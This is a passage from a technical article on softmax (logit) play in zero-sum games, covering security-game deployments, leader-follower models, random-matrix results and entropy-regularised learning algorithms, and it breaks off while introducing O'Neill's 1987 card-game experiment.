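| 0.5 | 0.723 | 0.669 | 0.579 | 0.462 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.606 | 0.553 |
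| 5 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.644 |
| ∞ (minimax) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If she overestimates his precision, she only gives up some of the gain, but if she underestimates it by a factor of more than about two, she earns less than the minimax value. In any zero-sum matrix game, a fixed strategy never earns more against a more precise softmax opponent, so its worst case over a range of λ2 is at the top of the range. A player who knows only that λ2 is at most 5 therefore gets the best guarantee by committing to the strategy that is best against λ2 = 5. If she knows no upper limit, the minimax strategy gives the best guarantee.

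The opponent may also not be a softmax player. *StratFormer* (2026) describes this risk in poker, where a best response to a model of the opponent can become highly exploitable if the model is wrong. A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly can limit it by adapting slowly. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) traces this line of work to studies such as Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), which set an explicit limit on how much a player may risk. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), an algorithm exploited weak card players far better than minimax play did while risking almost no money, though it began to exploit them later than a less cautious method. Its opponents included one who raised or called only with a king, and one who played the minimax strategy except for occasional random moves. Unlike a softmax opponent, they did not react to the algorithm's play, so the results do not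 show how well it would do against one.

### Use in security games

Researchers first applied commitment against softmax opponents in security planning. In a security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to random patrols, and an attacker watches them and then picks a target. The first deployed security-game system, ARMOR, began scheduling checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, but it modeled attackers as perfectly rational.

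Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, modelled the attacker as a softmax player and the defender as exact. They argued that the defender has a computer to choose her strategy, and that noise could only hurt her because the attacker sees her strategy before he responds. Noise can only hurt a player who has already found the best commitment, but it need not hurt a player at a simultaneous equilibrium, as the running example shows. They estimated λ from 80 people who played the attacker online in 35 game instances, choosing among eight gates, three of them guarded. The best-fitting λ was 0.55, compared with 0.76 from earlier data.

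*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of five defender strategies in the same kind of game, with 40 human attackers for each of seven payoff structures. In all seven structures, the strategy designed for softmax attackers earned more than the one designed for perfectly rational attackers, and the difference was statistically significant in five. None of the seven was zero-sum. Yang and his co-authors had left a zero-sum structure out of an earlier study, partly because several of the strategies they wanted to compare become identical in zero-sum games.

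The Coast Guard has used the resulting system, PROTECT, in the Port of Boston since April 2011, and An and colleagues believe it was the first field use of a quantal response model. The designers had no data on real attackers from which to estimate λ. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chose targets almost at random and one with λ = 4 concentrated on a single target, so they took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range. They chose λ = 1.5 because it gave the highest average payoff over that range. In simulations of a zero-sum version, the plan for λ = 1.5 beat the minimax plan throughout the range. When the simulated patrols failed to follow the plan exactly, it beat the minimax plan at every λ tested, from 0 to 6. The minimax plan leaves several targets equally exposed, so any lapse in coverage is likely to weaken one of them. These simulations show that the plan for λ = 1.5 tolerates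 errors in λ and in execution, but they assume that attackers respond by softmax.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, studied what happens when a defender hiding decoys in a computer network misestimates the attacker's λ. They compared a commitment designed for a softmax attacker with one designed for an exact attacker, pairing six assumed values of λ with six true values, all between 0.5 and 50. The softmax commitment did better in all 144 comparisons across four versions of the game. In one version, it reduced losses of about 77 points by between 0.03 and 0.49 points. A fixed softmax commitment designed for λ = 2 also did better than the exact-attacker commitment against 12 of 18 attackers with various decision rules, including some with normally distributed noise. It did slightly worse against four, all of which chose their single best target at least half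 the time.

The advantage came mainly from ties. The standard commitment against an exact attacker leaves several targets equally attractive to him and assumes that he will pick the one that hurts the defender least. A softmax attacker divides his attacks equally among them. In one version of the game, the defender expected to lose about 63 points but lost about 80. Ties matter here only because the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, targets that are equally attractive to the attacker cause the defender equal losses.

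## Softmax play with a first mover, and in large random games

The order of moves matters between softmax players, although it makes no difference between exact players who can use mixed strategies. Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, studies a model in which a minimising leader chooses by softmax, and a maximising follower sees the choice and responds by softmax. Ichikawa then derives the model's predictions for large random payoff matrices.

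Ichikawa writes β_min for the leader's inverse temperature and β_max for the follower's. In the notation used so far, the leader is the column player, with λ2 = β_min, and the follower is the row player, with λ1 = β_max.

### A leader who picks a single action

In the simplest version, he picks one column and she sees which one. If he has picked column j, she plays row i with probability proportional to exp(λ1 A_ij). He rates each column by a smoothed maximum of its entries,

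φ_j = (1/λ1) log Σ_i exp(λ1 A_ij),

and plays column j with probability proportional to exp(−λ2 φ_j). Applying the same smoothing to his own choice gives the nested softmax value,

V = −(1/λ2) log Σ_j exp(−λ2 φ_j).

In the running example, with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and both precisions equal to 1, φ is 2.127 for column 1 and 1.313 for column 2. He plays column 2 with probability 0.693. She then plays the better row 88% of the time after column 1 and 73% of the time after column 2, so she earns 1.048 on average. If she leads instead, she earns 0.252 on average.

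| λ, the same for both | Payoff if she leads | Payoff if they move together | Payoff if he leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.683 | 1.048 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.658 | 1.023 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.662 | 1.000 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.667 | 1 |

The bottom row shows that when the leader must show a single action, high precision leads to the largest row minimum if the leader is maximising and the smallest column maximum if the leader is minimising, rather than to the minimax value. Exact players who must announce one action get the same results.

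One can also write V as an optimisation problem in which both players face a cost for departing from uniform play. If averages replace the sums in the two formulas, then

V = min over y, max over x(·|j) of: expected payoff + D(y‖uniform)/λ2 − Σ_j y_j D(x(·|j)‖uniform)/λ1.

Here x(·|j) is her response to column j, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in the uniqueness proof. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) interprets such a divergence as the information processing required to move from a default distribution to a more deliberate one. Each unit of divergence carries a smaller penalty for a more precise player.

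This formula shows why the order of moves matters. In the simultaneous game, neither player can influence the other's entropy, so the game reduces to a single saddle function. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) defines its equilibrium in this form. When she sees his column, her response and its entropy depend on that column. He can therefore influence her entropy, and no single saddle function works for both orders of moves.

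The single-action version has the same follower behavior as McKelvey and Palfrey's move-by-move logit equilibrium but different leader behavior, although Ichikawa states that the two are exactly the same. In the move-by-move equilibrium, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, the leader takes the follower's strategy as fixed and so compares expected payoffs. Ichikawa's leader compares the φ_j, each of which equals the expected payoff plus 1/λ1 times the follower's entropy.

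The two models can rank the leader's actions differently. Suppose she leads in the running example with both precisions equal to 1. Row 1 earns her 0.238 on average and row 2 earns 0.269, so a move-by-move leader plays row 1 slightly less than half the time, with probability 0.492. But his response to row 2 is more random, and the nested formula lowers her rating of row 2 because of this randomness. Ichikawa's leader therefore plays row 1 with probability 0.546, even though it earns less. The payoffs are close, 0.254 in the move-by-move equilibrium and 0.252 in Ichikawa's model. If he leads, they are 1.002 and 1.048. The two leaders' ratings of an action differ by at most (log m)/λ1 when the follower has m actions, so the models agree in the limit of high precision.

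### A leader who commits to a mixed strategy

Most of Ichikawa's analysis concerns a different version, in which the leader draws a whole mixed strategy. Without the payoff weighting, every mixed strategy would be equally likely. The column player draws y with a density proportional to exp(−λ2 φ(y)), where φ(y) is the smoothed maximum of x'Ay over all the row player's mixed strategies x. The row player sees y, but not the column it will produce, and draws x with a density proportional to exp(λ1 x'Ay). The formulas for φ and V are the same as before, with integrals in place of sums.

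This version does lead to the minimax value. As her precision goes to infinity, φ(y) approaches the most she can earn against y. As his precision goes to infinity too, he concentrates on the strategies that minimize this maximum, which are his optimal strategies.

In the running example with both precisions equal to 1, she earns 0.793 if he leads and 0.679 if she leads. The order of moves still affects her payoff, but much less than when the leader reveals an action. The leader rarely draws an optimal strategy, and the follower sees the error and shifts towards strategies that exploit it. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, the leader chooses the best commitment without error.

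A λ for drawing mixed strategies is not comparable with a λ for choosing actions. When a player has 100 actions, nearly all mixed strategies spread their probability widely and earn similar payoffs against a given opponent, so the player needs a very large λ to favor the better ones.

Ichikawa also shows how to recover the simultaneous logit equilibrium from the nested model, by giving each mixed strategy a starting weight that grows exponentially with its entropy and then letting the precision of both draws go to infinity. The players then exactly optimise payoffs that include entropy terms, which is the saddle-point problem of the simultaneous game. With uniform starting weights and finite precision, the nested model differs from the simultaneous one.

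### Optimal play in large random games

To see how much softmax play changes the payoff in a typical game, we need to know what exact players get. The usual benchmark is a payoff matrix whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

In *Matrix Games, Mixed Strategies, and Statistical Mechanics* (1998), Berg and Engel used methods from physics to calculate the value of large random games and the share of actions that optimal players use. When both players have the same large number of actions, the typical value is close to zero and each player leaves about half the actions unused. Berg and Engel also showed that almost no action in such a game is dominated, which would require another strategy to beat it whatever the opponent does. A row goes unused because it earns less than the game's value against the column player's optimal strategy.

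The value of a particular matrix still varies around zero. Faris and Maier estimated from simulations in the 1980s that its standard deviation is about 1.6/n when each player has n actions. Cosson and Massoulié proved that it is of order 1/n, improving on the best earlier bound, which was of order 1/√n. Zhou (2026) then showed in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* that the standard deviation is close to π/(2n), or about 1.57/n, with proofs checked by computer in the language Lean.

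Zhou also proved that the number of actions each player uses varies around n/2 with variance n/8, half the variance of the number of heads in n independent fair coin tosses. With 100 actions a side, each player typically uses between 46 and 54. Optimal players use some of these actions more often than others. The sum of the squared probabilities is close to π/n, which for n = 100 is the same as for uniform play over about 32 actions.

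If payoffs are divided by their standard deviation, these results hold for any fixed, symmetric payoff distribution with finite, positive variance. They can fail if the distribution changes with n. In Zhou's example, each entry is n with probability 1/(2n²), −n with the same probability, and zero otherwise. Every entry has variance 1, but most such games have a value of exactly zero.

The probability that a game's value is exactly zero also depends on the payoff distribution. With normal entries, it is zero. If each entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability, one in eight two-by-two games has value zero, and all of these are versions of matching pennies. For large n, the probability shrinks roughly like ((3 + 2√2)/8)^n, or about 0.729^n.

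These results also give the payoff error of softmax players in the simultaneous game. At λ = 0 they play uniformly, and the payoff is the average of all n² entries. Cosson and Massoulié observe that the value of a matrix with normal entries is the sum of this average and an independent second part, which is the value of the matrix after subtracting the average from every entry. The payoff error of uniform play is the negative of this second part, which has variance (π²/4 − 1)/n². The error therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.21/n, or 0.012 when each player has 100 actions.

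Uniform play guarantees the row player much less. A column player who knows that the row player plays uniformly can pick the column with the lowest average payoff and hold her to about −0.25. So in a typical large game, two players who choose uniformly at random reach a payoff close to the minimax value, but either would lose about twenty times as much to an opponent who plays an exact best response.

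When the players move simultaneously, softmax noise also favours neither side on average. A square random matrix A has the same distribution as −A', and replacing A with −A' swaps the players and reverses the sign of the payoff. So if both players have the same precision λ, the logit equilibrium payoff averages exactly zero over all matrices, whatever the value of λ.

At high precision, the unused actions matter. Against his optimal strategy, her unused rows fall short of the value by amounts that follow the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation √(π/n). There are about n/2 such rows, and the closest typically falls short by only 4.4/n^1.5. When n = 100, this shortfall is 0.004, and the probability of playing that row stays appreciable until λ is in the hundreds. In a large game, mistakes therefore begin to decay exponentially only at high λ.

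A leader who must reveal a single action does far worse. Cosson and Massoulié note that the largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum are typically far from the value. With 100 normal payoffs in each row and column, the largest row minimum has a median of about −1.66, which in magnitude is more than 100 times the standard deviation of the value. In the single-action version of Ichikawa's model, a highly precise maximising leader gets the largest row minimum.

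When one player has more actions, the value shifts in that player's favour. In 1966 Thomas Cover found the exact probability that the value is positive, which is about 76% if she has 110 actions and he has 100. By Zhou's formula, her ten extra actions raise the average value by about 0.011, while the standard deviation of the value is about 0.016.

### The replica method

The random-game calculations of Berg and Engel and of Ichikawa use the replica method, from the physics of disordered materials. Ichikawa needs the average, over random matrices, of log Z, where Z is the integral inside the logarithm in the formula for V. Averaging a logarithm is hard, but averaging Z^r is feasible when r is a whole number, because Z^r describes r copies, or replicas, of the players facing the same matrix. Averaging over the matrix makes the copies depend on one another, but only through how much their strategies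 overlap. When the number of actions is large, a single set of overlaps dominates the integral. One then treats r as continuous and lets it go to zero, so that (Z^r − 1)/r approaches log Z.

The leader–follower model needs a second step of this kind. Ichikawa first assumes that each copy of the leader faces a positive whole number of copies of the follower, and at the end sets this number to −β_min/β_max, which is negative.

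Several steps in the calculation are unproven in this setting. A formula that is correct at whole numbers may not hold when extended to the values the calculation needs. The calculation also swaps the order of the limits of many actions and zero copies, and assumes a symmetric pattern of overlaps. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) calls the limit of zero copies "hazardous" and notes that it turns a search for a minimum into a search for any stationary point. Ichikawa presents all the results as conditional on these steps.

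Ichikawa and Hukushima's earlier study, *Statistical Mechanics of Min-Max Problems* (2024), used a separate temperature for each side. In a simpler, solvable case, their replica answer agreed with an exact calculation, which gives some reassurance about the replica method.

### The replica prediction for exact players

Ichikawa obtains predictions for exact players by letting the follower's precision go to infinity first and the leader's second. Suppose that she has m actions and he has n. Let Φ(a1) be the fraction of her actions that she uses and Φ(a2) the fraction of his that he uses, where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below a. Both players use the same number of actions, so

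m Φ(a1) = n Φ(a2).

The probabilities that she gives to her actions are distributed like the positive part of Z + a1, rescaled to sum to one. The same holds for him with a2. Define

s(a) = √E[(Z + a)₊²] / E[(Z + a)₊],

where the subscript + means that negative numbers become zero. The square root of the sum of her squared probabilities is then s(a1)/√m, and this is also the standard deviation of what a fresh random column would pay against her strategy. He leaves a column unused if it would pay her more than v*. This happens for a fraction 1 − Φ(a2) of columns, so v* must be a2 standard deviations above zero. The same argument for her unused rows gives a second expression for the value:

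v* = a2 s(a1)/√m = −a1 s(a2)/√n.

This and the equation for the number of actions determine a1 and a2. In a square game both are zero, so each player uses half the actions, the value is near zero, and each player's squared probabilities sum to π/n. If she has 100 actions and he has 200, then a1 is about 0.42 and a2 is about −0.44. Each player uses about 66 actions, and the value is about −0.066.

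Ichikawa's printed formula for the value is the one above multiplied by (1 + γ)/(2√γ), where γ = n/m. The formula above agrees with Berg and Engel's equations and with the argument about unused columns, so the printed one appears to have an error in the powers of γ. The factor is 1 in a square game, 1.004 when γ = 1.2, and 1.06 in the example with 100 and 200 actions.

Near the square case, the two formulas agree to first order. If he has a small fraction ε more actions than she does, the value is about −(π/(2√2)) ε/√n. Zhou proved a result with the same slope for games in which the numbers of actions differ by a multiple of √n. The proof does not use replicas, so it supports the replica predictions for exact players, but not for softmax players.

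### The second mover's advantage in random games

At finite precision, Ichikawa's clearest result concerns weak payoff randomness, when both players still draw their mixed strategies almost uniformly. Let σ measure the strength of the randomness. To first order, the typical payoff to the maximising follower, in Ichikawa's units, is

(2β_max − β_min)σ.

A more precise follower raises the payoff and a more precise leader lowers it, but the follower's precision has twice the effect. At equal precision the payoff is βσ, which is positive even though the minimax value of a large square game is close to zero. The payoff is zero only when the leader is twice as precise as the follower.

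In units where each matrix entry has variance 1, the same result is

average payoff ≈ (2λ1 − λ2)/(mn),

and one can derive this leading term without replicas. At low precision, a softmax player gains λ times the variance of the payoff over that player's own options.

1. The follower sees y. Over all her mixed strategies, the payoff against y has a variance of about Σ y_j²/m. For a y drawn uniformly from all mixed strategies, Σ y_j² averages about 2/n, so her gain is 2λ1/(mn).

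2. The leader does not see her draw and responds to her average play, which is nearly uniform. Against uniform play, the average payoff of a column has variance 1/m. Over his mixed strategies, the payoff then has a variance of about 1/(mn), so his gain is λ2/(mn).

The factor of 2 arises because the leader draws his strategy at random. If he always committed to uniform play, Σ y_j² would be 1/n and the follower's gain would be half as large. A randomly drawn strategy puts more weight on some actions than others, and she can respond to those weights because she sees them.

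The same argument applies to the other two timings. When each player has n actions, n is large and precision is very low, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Timing | Average payoff to the row player |
|---|---|
| Both choose actions at the same time | (λ1 − λ2)/n |
| He reveals a single column, then she chooses a row | about λ1 − λ2/n |
| He reveals a mixed strategy, then she draws one | (2λ1 − λ2)/n² |

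In the simultaneous game, if both players have the same precision, its effects on the payoff cancel. If he reveals a column first, she can respond to n separate payoffs, each with variance 1, while he can respond only to column averages, which have variance 1/n, so she has almost all the advantage.

The λs in the last line are typically much larger than in the other two. Ichikawa's scaling sets λ = β√σ (mn)^(3/4), so with σ = 1 and 100 actions a side, β = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 100. The average payoff is then about 0.01, a little less than the standard deviation of the minimax value. If β stays fixed while n grows, the follower's advantage shrinks like 1/√n but the variation in the value between matrices shrinks like 1/n, so in a large enough game the advantage is much larger than the variation.

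To first order, the payoff in Ichikawa's units does not depend on the ratio of the two players' action counts. Extra actions help only a player who selects among them, and at low precision both players still spread their probability almost evenly. The ratio first appears in the σ² term. For a square game with equal precisions, Ichikawa's coefficients give a payoff of βσ + 2β³σ². With σ = 1, the second term adds 2% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0.5, so the first-order formula is accurate only at low precision. The payoff cannot keep growing this way, because it returns to zero as both players approach exact play.

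### Free energy and what the simulations tested

Ichikawa's main formula at finite precision gives the free energy, which is the average of V divided by √(mn). Like the regularised value of a simultaneous game, it contains entropy terms and is not a payoff. Ichikawa integrates over all mixed strategies without dividing by the volume of the set, which adds a further constant. If every payoff is zero, the free energy is

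−√γ/β_min + 1/(√γ β_max),

where γ is again the leader's number of actions divided by the follower's. With γ = 0.8 and both β equal to 0.1, this comes to 2.24 in a game where nobody can win anything.

Weak payoff randomness adds (β_max − β_min/2)σ to the free energy, half of what it adds to the payoff. With σ = 1 in the same example, the free energy is about 2.29 and the payoff is about 0.10. The payoff is 2σ times the derivative of the free energy with respect to σ, so the constant term in the free energy drops out.

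Ichikawa ran two sets of simulations. The first compared the predictions for exact players with solutions by linear programming. The maximising player had 200 actions, the number for the minimising player varied, and each point was an average over 10 random seeds. The predicted value, share of actions used and sum of squared probabilities closely matched the simulated results. Berg and Engel had found similarly close agreement for the value and the share of actions used, with 200 actions for one player and 200 random matrices.

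The second set tested finite precision with 80 actions for the maximising player and 64, 80 or 96 for the minimising player. The follower's β was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and the leader's was 0.75 to 1.25 times that. Simulating the model directly is difficult because a few rare strategies of the leader can dominate the average. Ichikawa therefore moved 3,000 parallel chains of strategies from uniform play to the target precision in 1,000 small steps, and repeated this 10 times. The simulations estimated only the free energy, and these estimates agreed closely with the replica prediction.

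At β = 0.1 with unequal numbers of actions, nearly all of the free energy is the constant that remains when payoffs are zero, so agreement there is little evidence about the payoff. The comparison at β = 1 is more informative because, with γ = 0.8 and equal precisions, the constant falls to 0.22 while the first-order effect of the payoffs rises to 0.5. Ichikawa did not simulate the softmax payoff. The direct derivation above gives the first-order formula for that payoff, but the predictions at higher precision still depend on the unproved replica steps.

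## How play reaches the logit equilibrium, and its use in computing minimax strategies

Suppose the players in the running example take turns, each playing the softmax response to the other's latest strategy. Play settles at the logit equilibrium if both precisions are 1, but it cycles if both are 5. When he almost always plays column 1, she moves to row 1. He then moves to column 2, she moves to row 2, and he returns to column 1. Every probability in this cycle is within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Her payoff averages about 0.75 over the cycle, the same as under uniform play, compared with 0.662 at the equilibrium.

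### Why repeated responses cycle

The slopes of the two response curves explain the difference. In a two-by-two game, her probability p of row 1 changes by λ1Dp(1 − p) for each unit of change in his probability q of column 1. His q changes by −λ2Dq(1 − q) for each unit of change in p. After one response from each player, a small departure from equilibrium is therefore multiplied by

−λ1λ2D²p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

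Because the multiplier is negative, the error changes sign at each step. It shrinks to zero if the multiplier's absolute value is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the running example, the multiplier is −0.52 at λ = 1, −1.9 at λ = 2 and −11 at λ = 5, and it passes −1 at λ ≈ 1.42. At an interior equilibrium, p and q approach fixed values strictly between 0 and 1 as λ rises, so the multiplier grows in size like λ² and the iteration always stops converging once λ is large enough. If play approaches a pure equilibrium, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) shrink exponentially and the iteration remains stable.

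Zhuang, Di and Wu (2018), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, derive this condition and apply it to a constant-sum game about tennis. With each player's payoffs divided by that player's largest payoff, the equilibrium becomes unstable at a precision of about 3.7. They argue that an unstable logit equilibrium is of little use as a prediction because play would not reach it. Their argument assumes that players respond only to the opponent's latest strategy, and players with longer memories can reach the same equilibrium.

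### Smooth fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach optimal strategies in every zero-sum game. But the players' behaviour may not settle, because an exact best response is usually a single action and changes abruptly when the average crosses a threshold.

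Smooth fictitious play replaces the best response with a softmax response. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that in a two-player zero-sum game both the averages of past play and the choice probabilities converge to the logit equilibrium with probability one. This holds from any starting point and for any finite λ. The theorem also covers other smooth distributions of payoff shocks, for which play converges to the corresponding quantal response equilibrium. Smooth fictitious play can fail to converge in some other games, such as a three-player version of matching pennies.

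After t rounds, one more action moves the average only 1/(t + 1) of the way towards that action. If x and y now stand for the averages, and time s runs like log t, their expected motion is

dx/ds = (softmax response to y) − x,

dy/ds = (softmax response to x) − y.

Near the equilibrium of a two-by-two game, solutions of these equations spiral inwards. Their distance from the equilibrium shrinks like e^(−s) at every λ, but they circle faster when λ is higher.

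For larger games, the proof uses the regularised gap G, which is the most she could make F by changing x minus the least he could make F by changing y. Let x̂ and ŷ be the two softmax responses. As x moves towards x̂ and y towards ŷ, the term x̂'Aŷ appears in dG/ds twice with opposite signs and cancels. The concavity of entropy bounds the remaining terms, which gives dG/ds ≤ −G. The gap therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−s), or about 1/t. Hofbauer and Sandholm use a function that equals −G in the logit case and show that the random draws do not prevent convergence. The draws still leave fluctuations of order 1/√t in the averages.

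Exact fictitious play can be far slower. Samuel Karlin conjectured that its gap always falls at least as fast as t^(−1/2), up to a constant. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono refuted this in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) by constructing, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game whose gap falls only as t^(−1/k). For k = 4, each player has 20 actions, and reducing the gap tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Smooth fictitious play avoids this slow convergence at a fixed λ, but it converges to the logit equilibrium instead of to optimal strategies.

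### An algorithm with a geometric rate

Many methods for solving zero-sum games guarantee only that the average of their strategies approaches an equilibrium, while the strategies themselves may cycle. Researchers in reinforcement learning often want the last strategy, or last iterate, to be good, because the strategy may be a neural network, and many networks are difficult to average.

Cen and colleagues use entropy to obtain such a guarantee. Their predictive update method has a temperature τ = 1/λ and a step size η. From current strategies x and y, it first computes a prediction of the next pair:

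x̄_i ∝ x_i^(1−ητ) exp(η(Ay)_i),

ȳ_j ∝ y_j^(1−ητ) exp(−η(A'x)_j).

It then returns to x and y and takes the actual step, using payoffs against the predictions:

x_i(new) ∝ x_i^(1−ητ) exp(η(Aȳ)_i),

y_j(new) ∝ y_j^(1−ητ) exp(−η(A'x̄)_j).

The symbol ∝ means that each player divides the weights by their sum to obtain probabilities. Each player needs to know only what their own actions would earn, not the whole matrix.

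On a logarithmic scale, the new strategy is a weighted average of the old strategy and a softmax response, with weight ητ on the response. If η = 1/τ, the prediction is the softmax response itself, the update that leads to cycling. In the running example with λ = 5, the largest step size the theorem allows is 0.238, which gives the response a weight of about 0.048. Starting from uniform play, her softmax response plays row 1 with probability 0.924, and his plays column 1 with probability 0.076. One step of the algorithm instead gives probabilities of 0.524 and 0.465.

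An idealised version, in which each player responds to the other's new strategy, explains the geometric rate. Let (u, w) be the logit equilibrium and K the divergence D(u‖x) + D(w‖y).

1. Take logarithms of her update and subtract ητ times the logarithm of her equilibrium equation. For each row, log x_i(new) − (1 − ητ) log x_i − ητ log u_i equals η times the payoff of row i against y(new) − w, plus a constant.

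2. Multiply by x_i(new) − u_i and sum over the rows. Do the same for him and add the results. The payoff terms cancel, as they do in the proof that the equilibrium is unique.

3. Rearrange the logarithms that remain. The new K equals (1 − ητ) times the old K, minus other divergences that cannot be negative.

So each step multiplies K by at most 1 − ητ. Without entropy, τ is zero and the factor is 1, so this bound no longer guarantees that K shrinks.

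Nobody can run the idealised version directly, because it requires knowing the opponent's next strategy. Cen and colleagues proved that the predictions are accurate enough to preserve the same factor if η is at most 1/(τ + 2M), where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. They also proved a similar result for a variant that saves time by reusing the payoffs from the previous prediction. They tested both methods on random matrices with 100 actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. The errors fell geometrically, and faster at higher temperatures.

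The magnetic mirror descent of Sokota and colleagues needs no prediction. Its update is

x_i(new) ∝ [x_i ρ_i^(ητ) exp(η(Ay)_i)]^(1/(1+ητ)),

with a corresponding update for him. The reference strategy ρ, which they call the magnet, pulls play towards itself, and a uniform ρ leads to the logit equilibrium. The divergence shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ) per step, but the theorem requires η ≤ τ/M², a much smaller step when τ is small. The researchers compared it with both of Cen and colleagues' methods on four matrices from the board game Diplomacy, the largest with 50 actions a side. All three methods converged geometrically.

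### Choosing a temperature for minimax play

If the goal is to find optimal strategies, the entropy terms introduce bias, so a small error may require a high λ. But a high λ means a low τ, which moves the factor 1 − ητ closer to 1 and slows the algorithm.

The temperature that Cen and colleagues use for a target error of ε, τ = ε/(4(log m + log n)), leaves half of ε for the bias and half for stopping early. With 100 actions a side, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a start from uniform play, their theorem gives these figures for the predicted strategies:

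| Target ε | λ | Steps that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 370 | 8,700 |
| 0.01 | 3,700 | 121,000 |
| 0.001 | 37,000 | 1.55 million |

Ten times the accuracy takes somewhat more than ten times as many steps. The step count depends on the number of actions only through logarithms, so the method remains practical for large matrices. With magnetic mirror descent, the guaranteed number of steps grows with λ² instead of λ. At ε = 0.01, it is guaranteed to reduce the divergence by a factor of e in about 13.6 million steps, compared with 7,400 for the predictive method. Both figures are worst-case bounds, so a particular game may need fewer steps.

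Ma extended this approach in 2026 to networks of several players and games with a fixed number of stages. As before, the temperature is proportional to the target error, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The number of steps also grows with the square of the number of players and the cube of the number of stages.

### Lowering the temperature or moving the reference

Early steps can move faster at a higher temperature, so running every step at the final temperature wastes time. A simple schedule runs the algorithm at one temperature, then halves the temperature, which doubles λ, and continues from the strategies it found. Since the number of steps at each temperature is roughly proportional to λ, all the earlier stages together take about as long as the last. The user also doesn't have to choose the final error in advance.

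The other approach keeps the temperature fixed and updates the reference strategy. With a reference ρ, her equilibrium strategy x has x_i proportional to ρ_i exp(λ(Ay)_i). The solution of each game becomes the reference for the next. If play stops changing, x equals ρ, so exp(λ(Ay)_i) must be the same for every row she uses, and those rows all earn the same payoff. At an interior equilibrium, play is therefore exactly optimal even though λ is finite.

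If the reference starts out uniform, then after k rounds she plays a softmax response with precision kλ to the average of his k solutions. The precision rises even though every round uses the same temperature. In the running example with λ = 1, after enough rounds, each further round brings play about 17% closer to the optimal strategies. Regularized Nash Dynamics, the algorithm that Leal studied, also works this way.

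Sokota and colleagues tested both approaches on two poker games, a dice game and a small board game with hidden moves. They applied the update separately at each decision point, a version for which they had no convergence theorem. Both approaches did at least as well as counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for games with private information, but an improved version of that method, CFR+, did best. In Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, their method reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularised method had taken 200,000.

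The same family of methods can also find the logit equilibrium. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an algorithm combining entropy with a penalty for large changes in strategy reached this equilibrium in a small counting game at τ = 1.

### When players see only their own results

The algorithms above use the exact expected payoff of every action, but in many settings a player sees only the payoff of the action just taken. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proved that if players also cannot observe each other's actions, no method can guarantee that the error of their current strategies falls faster than T^(−1/4) after T rounds, although the error of their average strategies can fall at the rate T^(−1/2).

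The difference arises because a player learns less about the game as her opponent's play improves. In a two-by-two example, the opponent has an optimal strategy that makes both her actions earn the same in each of two possible games. Her own optimal strategy depends on which game they are playing, but she can tell the games apart only when he departs from his optimal strategy.

Their entropy-based algorithm matches the T^(−1/4) limit at a chosen final round. Its distance from the logit equilibrium is of order 1/(τ√T) and the bias is of order τ, so the two are of the same order when τ is of order T^(−1/4). With 100 actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees an error of 0.01 only after about 5.5 × 10^14 rounds.

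Fiegel and colleagues could not prove that steadily lowering the temperature works, though it would seem to remove the need to choose T in advance. The logit equilibrium may approach optimal play too slowly when one player's optimal strategy leaves some actions unused. Their method instead switches gradually from one run to another with a lower temperature, and the players must share a random number at the start so that they switch together.

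### Convergence without entropy

When players see every action's exact payoff, the last iterate can converge geometrically to optimal play without an entropy term. Earlier proofs of this for a method related to Cen and colleagues' assumed that each player has only one optimal strategy. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves this convergence for every zero-sum matrix game, using a form of regret matching, which favours actions that would have earned more in the past. The method works without restarts or changes to the payoffs, and its last iterate approaches a single pair of optimal strategies.

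Its rate depends on the equilibrium it reaches, so a user cannot calculate the number of steps from the size of the matrix the way the table above does. Entropy allows this calculation because the guaranteed rate depends only on the temperature, the step size and the largest payoff.

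## What experiments with constant-sum games show

In a typical laboratory test of minimax play, two people play the same small game many times for small sums of money. The logit equilibrium predicts how often they choose each action and how much they earn. Their choices often fit the logit equilibrium better than they fit the minimax strategies, but their average earnings fit both about equally well.

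### O'Neill's card game

Barry O'Neill published the best-known of these experiments in 1987. Each player holds a joker and three number cards, and both show a card at the same time. The row player wins if both show jokers or if they show different numbers.

| | Joker | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joker | win | lose | lose | lose |
| 1 | lose | lose | win | win |
| 2 | lose | win | lose | win |
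| 3 | lose | win | win | lose |

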